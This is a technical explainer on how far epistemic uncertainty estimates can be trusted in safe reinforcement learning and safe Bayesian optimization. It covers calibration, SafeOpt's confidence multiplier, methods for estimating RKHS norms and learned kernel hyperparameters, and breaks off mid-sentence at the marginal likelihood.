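# How far epistemic uncertainty estimates can be trusted for safety decisions

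## Uncertainty estimates and the safety decisions that rest on them

In safe reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act by trial and error, but some measure of harm must stay below a limit. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run of the task from start to reset. The designers define a reward for doing the task well and a cost for harm, such as one point for every moment a car's wheels skid. The cost limit is the highest total cost they allow in an episode.

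Trying a policy on the real machine is the simplest way to learn its cost, but it can do the damage that the limit should prevent. Many designs therefore begin with a learned model that predicts the next state of the system from the present state and action. Engineers run candidate policies in this model, feeding its predictions back in as inputs, to produce a predicted sequence called a rollout. Rollouts damage nothing, but the model has errors, so a policy that meets the limit in the model can still exceed it on the real machine. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper bound on the gap between true and predicted cost, and the bound grows with the model's error along the rollout.

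Safety decisions usually allow for what a model does not capture by adding a margin to its prediction. This margin comes from the same data and modelling choices as the prediction, so it can be wrong for the same reasons.

### The decision rule

In its simplest form the rule accepts a policy $\pi$ if

$$\hat{J}_c(\pi) + \beta \, s(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the predicted cost per episode, $d$ is the cost limit, and $s$ is the spread, a method's estimate of its uncertainty about the prediction. The confidence multiplier $\beta$ is the margin the designers want, measured in spreads.

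Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the predicted cost is 19, the spread is 2.5 and the multiplier $\beta$ is 2. The bound is 19 + 2 × 2.5 = 24, so the rule accepts the policy. If the spread should have been three times as large, 7.5, the correct bound is 19 + 2 × 7.5 = 34 and the rule should have rejected the policy. Nothing in the first calculation reveals the error. A smaller error would also change the decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule rejects the policy if the correct spread is above 3 or the correct $\beta$ is above 2.4.

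The limit of 25 in this rule applies to the expected cost, the average over many episodes. A policy with a true expected cost of 24 may well exceed 25 in a good share of episodes without breaking the rule.

Published algorithms use several variants of the rule. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set no fixed limit and search for the policy that minimises the expected cost plus $\beta$ times its standard deviation. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, steer a simulated vehicle around pedestrians by minimising a weighted sum of predicted collision probability, the variance of that prediction, and time to the goal. Ma and colleagues add a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step and require the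 total to stay under a limit. The most elaborate variant here is SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, run during the episode. At each step it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if a known cautious policy took over after the next action. Once the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

The experiments of Ma and colleagues show how much depends on the multiplier. They first derived a penalty that guarantees safety in small problems with countable states, but it was so conservative that there might be no acceptable policy left. They replaced it with a scaled-down heuristic and tested several fixed multipliers. On a simulated running robot and an image-based racing game, low multipliers led to violations, and the highest often stopped the system from learning the task at all. Their method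 raises the multiplier after an episode whose true cost exceeded the limit and lowers it after one that stayed below. On 100 random grid worlds, this gave no violations during training, while every fixed multiplier gave some. The running robot broke its speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes. These are good results, but the correction uses the true cost of policies that have already run, so it cannot establish beforehand whether the first multiplier is large enough.

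### Two kinds of uncertainty

The margin should reflect ignorance about the system, which is different from randomness in the system. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic: it comes from limited data or knowledge, and more of either could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

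The phrase "of the same kind" matters because uncertainty that is irreducible under one description can disappear under another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two overlapping classes of points become perfectly separable once a second measurement is available. For reasons like this, some researchers doubt that reducible and irreducible uncertainty can be cleanly separated, but the working distinction is enough to follow the calculations.

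If a system must act immediately in every case, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. The source does matter when the decision rule allows the system to refuse, because collecting more data makes sense if the uncertainty comes from ignorance but is useless if it comes from noise.

Two formulas do the splitting. Both treat the model as having unknown parameters $\theta$, with a probability distribution over the values that fit the data. The law of total variance divides the variance of a predicted outcome $y$ at input $x$:

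$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term is the average noise that remains when the parameters are known. The second is how much the mean prediction varies with the parameters. Suppose two equally plausible models predict episode costs of 16.5 and 21.5. Their mean is 19 and their standard deviation is 2.5, as in the running example. If each model also predicts random variation between episodes with a standard deviation of 4, the total variance is 16 + 6.25 = 22.25, and its square root is about 4.7. Someone who uses 4.7 in the decision rule instead of the epistemic 2.5 gets a bound of 28.4 and rejects the policy.

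The second formula uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and suits yes-or-no outcomes better than variance does:

$$H[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[y; \theta \mid x]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between outcome and parameters, which is the expected drop in uncertainty about $y$ from learning $\theta$. If two models both put the chance of a collision at 50%, total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model puts it at 10% and the other at 90%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but each model's prediction is fairly certain (0.47 bits), and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic.

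Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on data with uneven noise and sampling. The epistemic term rose where they had sampled few points, as it should, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They also connect the epistemic part of the cost variance with model bias, the squared difference between real and predicted cost. This connection assumes that the true parameters were drawn from the distribution the method computed. If they lie far outside it, the epistemic variance can be small even when the bias is large.

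### Three ways to compute a spread

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, fixed by a mean and a kernel, where the kernel says how strongly the values at two inputs are related. After $t$ noisy observations $y_t$, and with the prior mean set to zero, the prediction and its variance at a new input are, in the form that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give them,

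$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

$K_t$ holds the kernel values between the observed inputs, $k_t(x)$ holds those between $x$ and the observed inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. The spread $\sigma_t(x)$ starts at its prior value and shrinks near data. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single observation, a point whose kernel value with the observed input is 0.9 has a spread of about 0.44, while a point with kernel value 0 keeps a spread of 1. The observed values $y_t$ affect the mean but not the variance, so with a fixed kernel the spread is the same however surprising the measurements are. The kernel's length scale, the distance over which the relation between inputs fades, determines how far from the data the spread still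 shrinks.

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single fitted value of each weight with a probability distribution. The designers choose a prior over the weights, the data turn it into a posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, and the prediction is an average over that posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of useful size, so in practice one draws several sets of weights from an approximation, runs the network with each, and takes the standard deviation of the mean predictions as the spread. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) say in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the quality of the result therefore depends on how good the approximation is and whether the prior is right. Depeweg and colleagues saw the effect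 of the approximation directly. One setting of their approximation split the uncertainty much like Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slower sampling method they treat as the gold standard, but two other settings did not.

Deep ensembles avoid the posterior altogether. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several ordinary networks, five by default, on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. Every network $m$ gives a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The combined variance is

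$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\big) - \mu_*^2(x),$$

with $\mu_*$ the average of the means. Rearranged, this is the law of total variance again: the average noise variance plus the variance of the means. The second part is the disagreement of the members, and its square root serves as the spread. Nothing in the procedure compares that disagreement with actual errors. It can also shrink for reasons unrelated to knowledge, as Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

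An algorithm described as penalizing epistemic uncertainty may actually penalize the noise term. Ma and colleagues present their penalty as one for epistemic uncertainty, but their version for ordinary state inputs uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, which belongs to the noise term in the formula above. Their image-based version does use disagreement between ensemble members.

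### Three strengths of calibration

All three methods will produce a number at any input, but the number is meaningful only if the predictions are calibrated. This means that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time. A model can be calibrated without being accurate, and vice versa. Several statistics measure calibration, but we first have to decide which cases the 95% should hold over. There are three options, which differ greatly in strength.

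The weakest form of coverage is marginal coverage, which means that 95% of true values fall inside their intervals on average across all the cases that might come up. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the doctor's intervals can be wrong for all of them and still achieve 95% coverage, as long as they are right for everyone else.

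Conditional coverage, or coverage at each input, requires 95% coverage for every kind of patient separately. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, and proved that no method can do essentially better than giving everybody 99.5% intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, a 2025 paper, still treats such limits as fundamental. Anyone who claims reliable intervals at each input is therefore relying on some assumption about the system, such as smoothness.

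Coverage at all inputs and times at once is stronger again. Fiedler and colleagues write it, for an unknown function $f$, as

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t \sigma_t(x) \ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t \ge 1\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With probability $1-\delta$, the error stays within the margin at every input and in every round of data collection. This guarantee applies to the underlying function, whereas the first two kinds of coverage apply to a single new outcome, including its noise, and allow misses at a small, steady rate.

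The decision rule, as learning systems use it, needs the third kind. A bound that is reliable for one policy would be enough if someone chose that policy before collecting the data. But a learning system uses the bounds to choose among many policies. If it considers 20, and each bound independently has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 64%. Searching increases the risk further, because a policy is more likely to pass if its bound understates its cost. The margins have to hold only where the chosen policy goes, but nobody can identify that region in advance, so the proofs assume the bound holds everywhere.

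Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem explicitly assumes a "well-calibrated" model in exactly this sense, with the true dynamics inside the margins at every state and action in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also convert the margin on the next state into a margin on cost, using a multiplier that contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount that makes later costs count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 99, so a small understatement of the spread per step becomes a large one per episode. In practice, they suggest approximate methods such as ensembles, and recalibration afterward, which adjusts the intervals until stated and observed frequencies agree on held-out data. Recalibration gives coverage only on average, which is much weaker than what the theorem assumes.

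### How a policy creates its own distribution shift

Even average coverage holds only for cases like those used to establish it. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions a model was fitted on and those it encounters in use. Many shifts have outside causes, such as changing weather or an aging sensor. The decision rule also causes a shift, because the new policy determines which states the system will visit.

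The data come from some earlier policy. Depeweg and colleagues used such data from an industrial simulator, where the earlier policy had varied its actions only a little and left large parts of the state space unexplored. Optimisation then looks for a better policy, which will generally act differently. The intervals described earlier fail in 5% of recorded cases. If those cases make up a single rarely visited region and the new policy spends half its time there, coverage falls from 95% to 50%, although the model and its intervals have not changed.

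The search can also favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and errors accumulate over a rollout (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Towards Safe World Models*). An optimiser cannot distinguish a region where the model wrongly predicts low cost from one where the cost really is low. In an example from Depeweg and colleagues, a policy optimised without any margin matched its predictions for about 20 steps, after which its real cost drifted away from the predicted cost. With a penalty on epistemic uncertainty, the two stayed close and the real cost was lower.

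So the spread of predictions can guide safety decisions, provided it grows where the training data has gaps. Lütjens and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They trained a collision predictor on obstacles to the right of a vehicle, then placed an obstacle on the left. The predictions there were wrong, but their variance rose, and a controller that penalises variance would have kept its distance. They estimated the variance using several networks and repeated random deactivation of units, and noted that random deactivation alone had given overconfident results on novel inputs in earlier work.

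Pedestrians add a further difficulty because they react to the vehicle. A record of how people walked around one vehicle does not show how they will walk around one that behaves differently, even at positions the record covers well. Lütjens and colleagues therefore run each new policy in their simulator and retrain on the results. Outside a simulator, this would mean using each new policy on the road before there are data on how pedestrians react to it. SOOPER reduces this risk by starting from a policy assumed to be safe and returning to it when the pessimistic bound reaches the limit, but it still computes that bound from the spread, even in states the system is visiting for the first time.

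## SafeOpt: Gaussian process bounds with a guessed multiplier and norm

SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, is an algorithm for tuning a real system by trial while avoiding unsafe settings. Like SOOPER, it starts from something known to be safe and moves outward only as far as its bounds allow, but it does not predict states or rollouts. Each trial runs the system at one setting and returns one noisy score. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the scores and uses it to choose the next setting, which makes it a form of Bayesian optimization.

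A setting $x$ is safe if its true score $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. In controller tuning the score measures how well the machine performs, and in a medical treatment it might be the patient's comfort. Because high scores are good here, the decision rule is reversed, and the prediction minus the margin has to stay above the threshold. It is still common to model the unknown functions with a Gaussian process and allow trials only in regions that are safe with high probability, according to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026).

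### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Before the first trial, the engineer must supply a set of settings known to be safe, the threshold $h$, a rule for the multiplier $\beta_t$, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is an upper limit on how much the score can change per unit of distance. Each round then has five steps.

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all scores so far and compute the band $\mu(x) \pm \beta_t \sigma(x)$ at every candidate setting. Where an earlier round gave a tighter limit, keep that one. This gives a lower limit $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper limit $u_t(x)$.
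2. Extend the safe set. A setting $x'$ joins if some $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
3. Find the safe settings that could be the best one, meaning those whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit in the set.
4. Find the safe settings that could expand the set, meaning those with $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some $x'$ still outside it.
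5. Among the settings from steps 3 and 4, try the one with the widest band.

Suppose the threshold is 10, the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, and the band at some safe setting runs from 12 to 16. The lower limit is 2 above the threshold, so every setting within 0.5 units of it is also safe. If a new measurement there showed that the score is 16, the safe region would extend 1.5 units from that setting. The setting is therefore worth trying even if it is unlikely to be the best.

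SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set. If a band that is too narrow lets in an unsafe setting, it stays there whatever later measurements show, and step 5 may choose it.

Engineers have applied SafeOpt and its variants to tuning quadrotor controllers (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2016), automated deep brain stimulation (Sarikhani and colleagues, 2021), and robot learning. Others have used a related method to tune a particle accelerator. The quadrotor variant dropped the Lipschitz constant, so its safe set depended only on the Gaussian process band, with the multiplier $\beta$ fixed at 2. Other groups set $\beta$ to 3 or 4. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation before theirs used a rule of thumb like these rather than a value of $\beta$ backed by a proof. They acknowledge that several of these projects, including the quadrotor work, reported success.

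### The multiplier that the proof requires

A multiplier of 2 looks natural because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of its mean. That would be the right reading if nature had drawn $f$ at random from the Gaussian process and we cared about one input. SafeOpt faces one fixed, unknown function, and needs the band to contain it at all inputs and in all rounds at once. A valid multiplier for this is

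$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}, \qquad B \ge \|f\|_k.$$

$B$ is an upper bound on $\|f\|_k$, the RKHS norm of the true function, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel $k$. $R$ bounds the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. As before, $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance, $K_t$ the matrix of kernel values and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. The determinant measures how much the trials can reveal about the function. It grows with each trial, and faster when the trials are far apart, because each one then adds something new.

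With a prior variance of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\lambda = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a norm of 10, the multiplier is 13.7 after one measurement. It is 14.1 after 20 measurements at the same setting and 20.1 after 20 at settings that are unrelated under the kernel. All three are far above 2, and the norm accounts for most of the first two.

The formula has a history that helps explain why so few people used one. Srinivas and colleagues published the first bound of this type in 2010, for bounded noise, and the original SafeOpt paper relied on it. It has large numerical constants. In 2017 Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a tighter version,

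$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)},$$

where $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most that any $t-1$ measurements could reveal about the function. This quantity can be hard to compute, and it assumes the most informative measurements instead of the ones the algorithm actually made. The determinant avoids both problems. Fiedler and colleagues trace that form to Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis and remark that machine learning researchers have seldom used it. They call SafeOpt with this multiplier Real-β-SafeOpt. A computer can evaluate everything in it except the norm, which the user has to provide.

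### What the norm measures

For a function that is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, the norm is

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)}.$$

Other functions in the kernel's space are limits of such sums. The norm is large when the function's outputs differ a lot between inputs whose high kernel value implies similar outputs. If two inputs have a kernel value of 0.9, a function with value 1 at both has a norm of at least about 1.03. A function with value 1 at one input and −1 at the other has a norm of at least about 4.47. If the kernel value were 0.1, that second minimum would be only 1.49.

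*Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the same thing in terms of frequencies. The kernel gives each frequency component of a function a weight, and the squared norm is the sum of each component's energy divided by its weight. High-frequency components have small weights, so a little fast variation adds a lot to the norm.

The norm also limits how large the function's values can be. With a prior variance of 1, a function of norm 10 stays between −10 and 10 everywhere. Far from any data, the Gaussian process predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a multiplier of 2 gives a band from −2 to 2, which can miss the function. The formula gives a band wider than ±10, which contains it.

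### Experiments with right and wrong values

Fiedler and colleagues tested a guessed multiplier, $\beta = 2$, on 100 random functions of one variable. They generated the functions, each with a norm of 10, using the squared exponential kernel, a common choice that produces very smooth functions. For each function they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process to each data set with the correct kernel and length scale, and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, the band missed part of the function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

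The standard deviation is more informative than the average. It is not far from the roughly 4,450 we would see if the band always failed for some functions and never for the rest. The band failed most of the time for some functions and hardly ever for many others. A new set of measurements will not help a user who has one of the bad functions.

In the preprint, the functions are defined on the interval from −2 to 2, and the check covers all of it, but the measurements come only from 0 to 1. Three quarters of the interval therefore has no data, and a band that falls back to ±2 there will miss any function that rises above 2 there. The published version reports the same figures but defines the functions only from 0 to 1. If the preprint's description is right, much of the failure could come from regions that SafeOpt would enter only gradually, if at all.

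Stronger evidence comes from running SafeOpt itself. Fiedler and colleagues set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the largest slope they found. With $\beta = 2$, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the valid formula, the true norm of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, it tried none. When they put a norm of 2.5 into the formula instead, 1,338 of 10,000 runs had a violation, although the nominal limit was 1%.

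The main text presents these counts as results for one randomly generated function. The results table shows that they are also the worst among 100 functions, and the averages are much lower:

| Multiplier | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
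| Formula, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |

Final performance is the share of the gap between the threshold and the function's maximum that the best setting found by the algorithm closes.

With the norm set to 2.5, violations occurred in 0.859% of all runs, below the promised 1%. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function the failure rate was 13 times the promised rate. An engineer tunes only one system, so a low average across functions does not show that the guarantee holds for that system.

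Given these averages, the published successes with $\beta = 2$ prove little. If each of 20 projects had a 3.95% chance of a violation, all 20 would finish without one about 45% of the time. Nobody knows whether real controllers resemble these test functions, so the true chance could be higher or lower. Fiedler and colleagues do not object to a constant multiplier when a crash only wastes an experimental run, because engineers can adjust the constant until crashes become rare. They designed their tests for cases where one violation damages a robot or harms a patient. Engineers cannot tune the constant in those cases, because the margin has to be right on the first trial.

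### Why a very large guess does not help

Choosing a huge norm when the true one is unknown can keep SafeOpt from getting started. In the last two rows of the table, 30% of runs never got started even with the true norm, and doubling it raised this to 68%.

The earlier example shows why. After one measurement at the starting point, the spread there is about 0.1. With a norm of 10 and a multiplier of 13.7, the margin is about 1.4, so the starting point has to score roughly 1.4 above the threshold before SafeOpt can add any neighbour. With a norm of 20, the margin is about 2.4. If the starting point scores only 1 above the threshold, one measurement is not enough with either norm. With $\beta = 2$, the margin is 0.2 and SafeOpt can add neighbours immediately. Repeating the measurement shrinks the spread, but each repeat is another run of the real system, and the algorithms in this experiment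 had only 20 trials each.

There is also no natural scale for judging whether a guessed norm bound is large. An engineer can call an assumed maximum temperature of 500 degrees cautious because the machine normally runs at 80, but has no similar reference for a norm bound of 50 on a particular controller.

### Why engineering knowledge does not supply the norm

Several exact expressions for the norm exist, but Fiedler and colleagues reviewed them and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. For many kernels the norm is a weighted energy of the function's frequencies, which an engineer rarely knows for an unknown score. Other expressions define the norm through the function's values on finer and finer grids. They need exact values, but SafeOpt has only noisy ones, and any finite grid generally gives only a lower bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety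 in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, that typical engineering knowledge cannot at present produce an upper bound.

Engineers often know how fast a quantity can change, but a limit on the slope does not limit the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) computes exact norms for a set of test functions on the interval from −1 to 1, using three Matérn kernels of differing smoothness. The absolute value function has a slope of at most 1. Its norm is 1.53 under the roughest kernel but infinite under the other two, because it has a kink at zero. For $\sin(2\pi x)$, the norm is 4.5, 21.2 or 64.7, depending on the kernel. Because the norm depends on both the function and the kernel, a user who changes the kernel needs a new bound. An error in the kernel's length scale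 can also make a correct norm useless.

Despite this, theoretical work still assumes that the bound is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known $B$ in its problem setup and lists papers from 2010 to 2025 that do the same. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to remove the norm from the safety rule and rely on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, which engineers can at least interpret. Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data.

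### Estimating the norm from random functions

With noise-free measurements, the norm of the kernel interpolant is a lower bound on the true function's norm, but SafeOpt needs an upper bound. The interpolant has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the measurements, and the true function is one of them. More measurements raise the lower bound toward the true value, but no finite set of them rules out a sharp spike between two measured points.

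Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, add randomness to get above the lower bound. In each round they generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the data up to noise and differ elsewhere. They compute the norm of each, sort the norms, discard some of the largest as outliers and take the largest that remains as $B_t$. With $m$ random functions, the number $r$ that they may discard has to satisfy

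$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{m}{i} \gamma^i (1-\gamma)^{m-i} \le \kappa.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the accepted chance that the estimate is too low, and $1-\kappa$ is the confidence in that statement. The paper's values of $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$ allow somewhat fewer than 80 of the 1,000 to be discarded. A neural network supplies an additional minimum for the estimate, but the proof does not need it.

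The safety theorem is weaker than the original. With confidence $1-\kappa$, all trials are safe with probability at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$. In the experiments this is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, compared with 99% when the norm is known. The proof also keeps the smaller of the old and new estimates in each round, so if an early estimate is too low, later data that point to a larger norm do not raise it.

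The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same probability distribution. A real system has one fixed function, and no one can sample from the process that produced it, so Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they have in effect put a prior on the function. They reply that a fixed guess for the norm is also prior knowledge, while theirs at least improves as data arrive. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the assumption still can't be tested, because a handful of measurements from one function cannot show whether it is a typical member of a random family.

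Their numerical test does little to challenge this assumption. They created 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and the method underestimated the norm of 2 of them, or 1%, well within the 10% it allows. But they built these functions as sums of randomly placed kernels, much as they built the random functions the method uses for comparison.

The other experiments show that the approach can work in practice. On an artificial function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt did not find the best setting in the available trials with a guessed norm of 25, and it tried unsafe settings with a guessed norm of 1. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum. It also had no violations on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander that crashed when SafeOpt ran with a small norm. On a real inverted pendulum, it tuned two controller settings over 30 trials, all safe.

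In these experiments Tokmak and colleagues also estimate a separate norm for small cubes around each trial, because the norm over the whole range can be enormous. In their example, a system's state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. The state settles down with $a = 0.9999$ and grows without limit with $a = 1.0001$, so a tiny change in the setting makes the score drop sharply. Smaller norms allow wider exploration away from such a drop. But the safe trials all lie on one side of the drop, where the scores may show no sign of it, and the estimate there depends heavily on whether the random functions include such drops.

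### Estimating the norm by extrapolation

Wenzel and colleagues avoid random functions and use a recent result about how quickly kernel interpolants improve. Let $s_h$ be the interpolant on a grid whose largest gap is $h$. The squared norms add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \|s_h\|_k^2 + \|f - s_h\|_k^2.$$

Only the first term on the right can be computed. For kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, the second term shrinks like a power of $h$ when the function is smoother than the kernel requires. This faster convergence is called superconvergence. Wenzel and colleagues interpolate on finer and finer grids, fit the curve $c - c'h^{b}$ to the computed squared norms, and read off $\sqrt{c}$, the norm the curve gives at $h = 0$. A second algorithm estimates an upper bound by fitting the differences between successive interpolants and summing the remaining ones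 as a geometric series.

On functions whose true norms Wenzel and colleagues could calculate, both algorithms were accurate to within about half a percent. They say that the second always gave an upper bound, but their table contains one exception. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ under the roughest kernel, it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true value of 4.49880. The difference would hardly matter in use, but it confirms that the result is an estimate. Wenzel and colleagues make the same point, comparing it to using the normal approximation on a finite sample.

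They then tried the method on a controller for a chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimization problem at every step, which can be too slow, so engineers replace it with a fast approximation and need to bound its error. The estimated norm was about 46. With an approximation built from 50 random points, the resulting error bound held at every point of a 100 by 100 grid.

With this method, users can check whether the function lies in the kernel's space, an assumption that usually goes unexamined. If it doesn't, the norms of the interpolants keep growing as the grid gets finer. The extra smoothness is harder to confirm, although the fitted power gives some indication. The theory does not yet cover the squared exponential kernel that Fiedler and colleagues used in their main experiments.

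The greater obstacle is that Wenzel and colleagues assume the function can be measured safely and without noise at every point on a dense grid. They used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two, so for now the method suits only problems with few dimensions. The reactor controller meets these conditions because it is a computation that engineers can run as often as they like. A quadrotor or a patient does not, since SafeOpt needs the norm before it can tell which measurements are safe. Engineers could apply the method to a simulator of the quadrotor, but this would give the norm of the simulated score, which may be smoother than the real score.

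## Gaussian processes whose kernel settings are learned from the data

SafeOpt's guarantee assumes that the user has the right kernel before the first trial. In practice most users pick a type of kernel and let the measurements determine its settings, which the literature calls hyperparameters. For the squared exponential kernel with one input,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

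the settings are the signal variance $s^2$, which determines how far the function typically strays from its mean, and the length scale $\ell$. The assumed noise variance $\lambda$ is a third. A function of several inputs usually gets a separate length scale for each. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026), a paper on keeping partly unknown systems inside a safe region, describes the common procedure: find the settings that make the data most probable, then hold them fixed when computing the safety bounds.

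### How the length scale determines the spread

Suppose the signal variance is 1 and there is a single noise-free measurement, at input 0. At distance 1, the kernel value is $k = \exp(-1/(2\ell^2))$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. The prediction there is $k$ times the measured value, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$.

| Length scale | Spread at distance 1 | Prediction if the measured value is 1 | Prediction if it is 5 |
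|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 4.73 |

An engineer who uses a length scale of 3 when 0.5 is correct gets a spread that is a third of what it should be. In the example with the cost limit of 25, an error of that size made the decision rule accept a policy it should have rejected.

The spread is the same whether the measured value is 1 or 5, even though a value of 5 is five prior standard deviations from the mean and should raise doubts about the settings. More data do not correct this as long as the settings stay fixed. Suppose the length scale is 3, the first measurement is 0, and the engineer takes a second one at distance 1. The prediction there is 0 with a spread of 0.32, but the measurement is 3, more than nine spreads away. The spread at distance 2 still falls from 0.60 to 0.14, just as it would have if the measurement had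 matched the prediction. The multiplier $\beta_t$ is also unaffected by the measured value, since its determinant depends only on the inputs.

Refitting the kernel would widen the band, because the likelihood for these two measurements is highest at the shortest length scale the engineer allows. But the proof behind the band takes the kernel as given, so it does not cover a kernel chosen with the same data. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) leaves this gap as an open question. In SafeOpt, a wider band can also come too late, because an unsafe setting stays in the safe set once an overlong length scale has let it in.

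### Fitting the settings to a few measurements

The usual fitting method maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the measurements $y$ under the Gaussian process with given settings. For $N$ measurements its logarithm is

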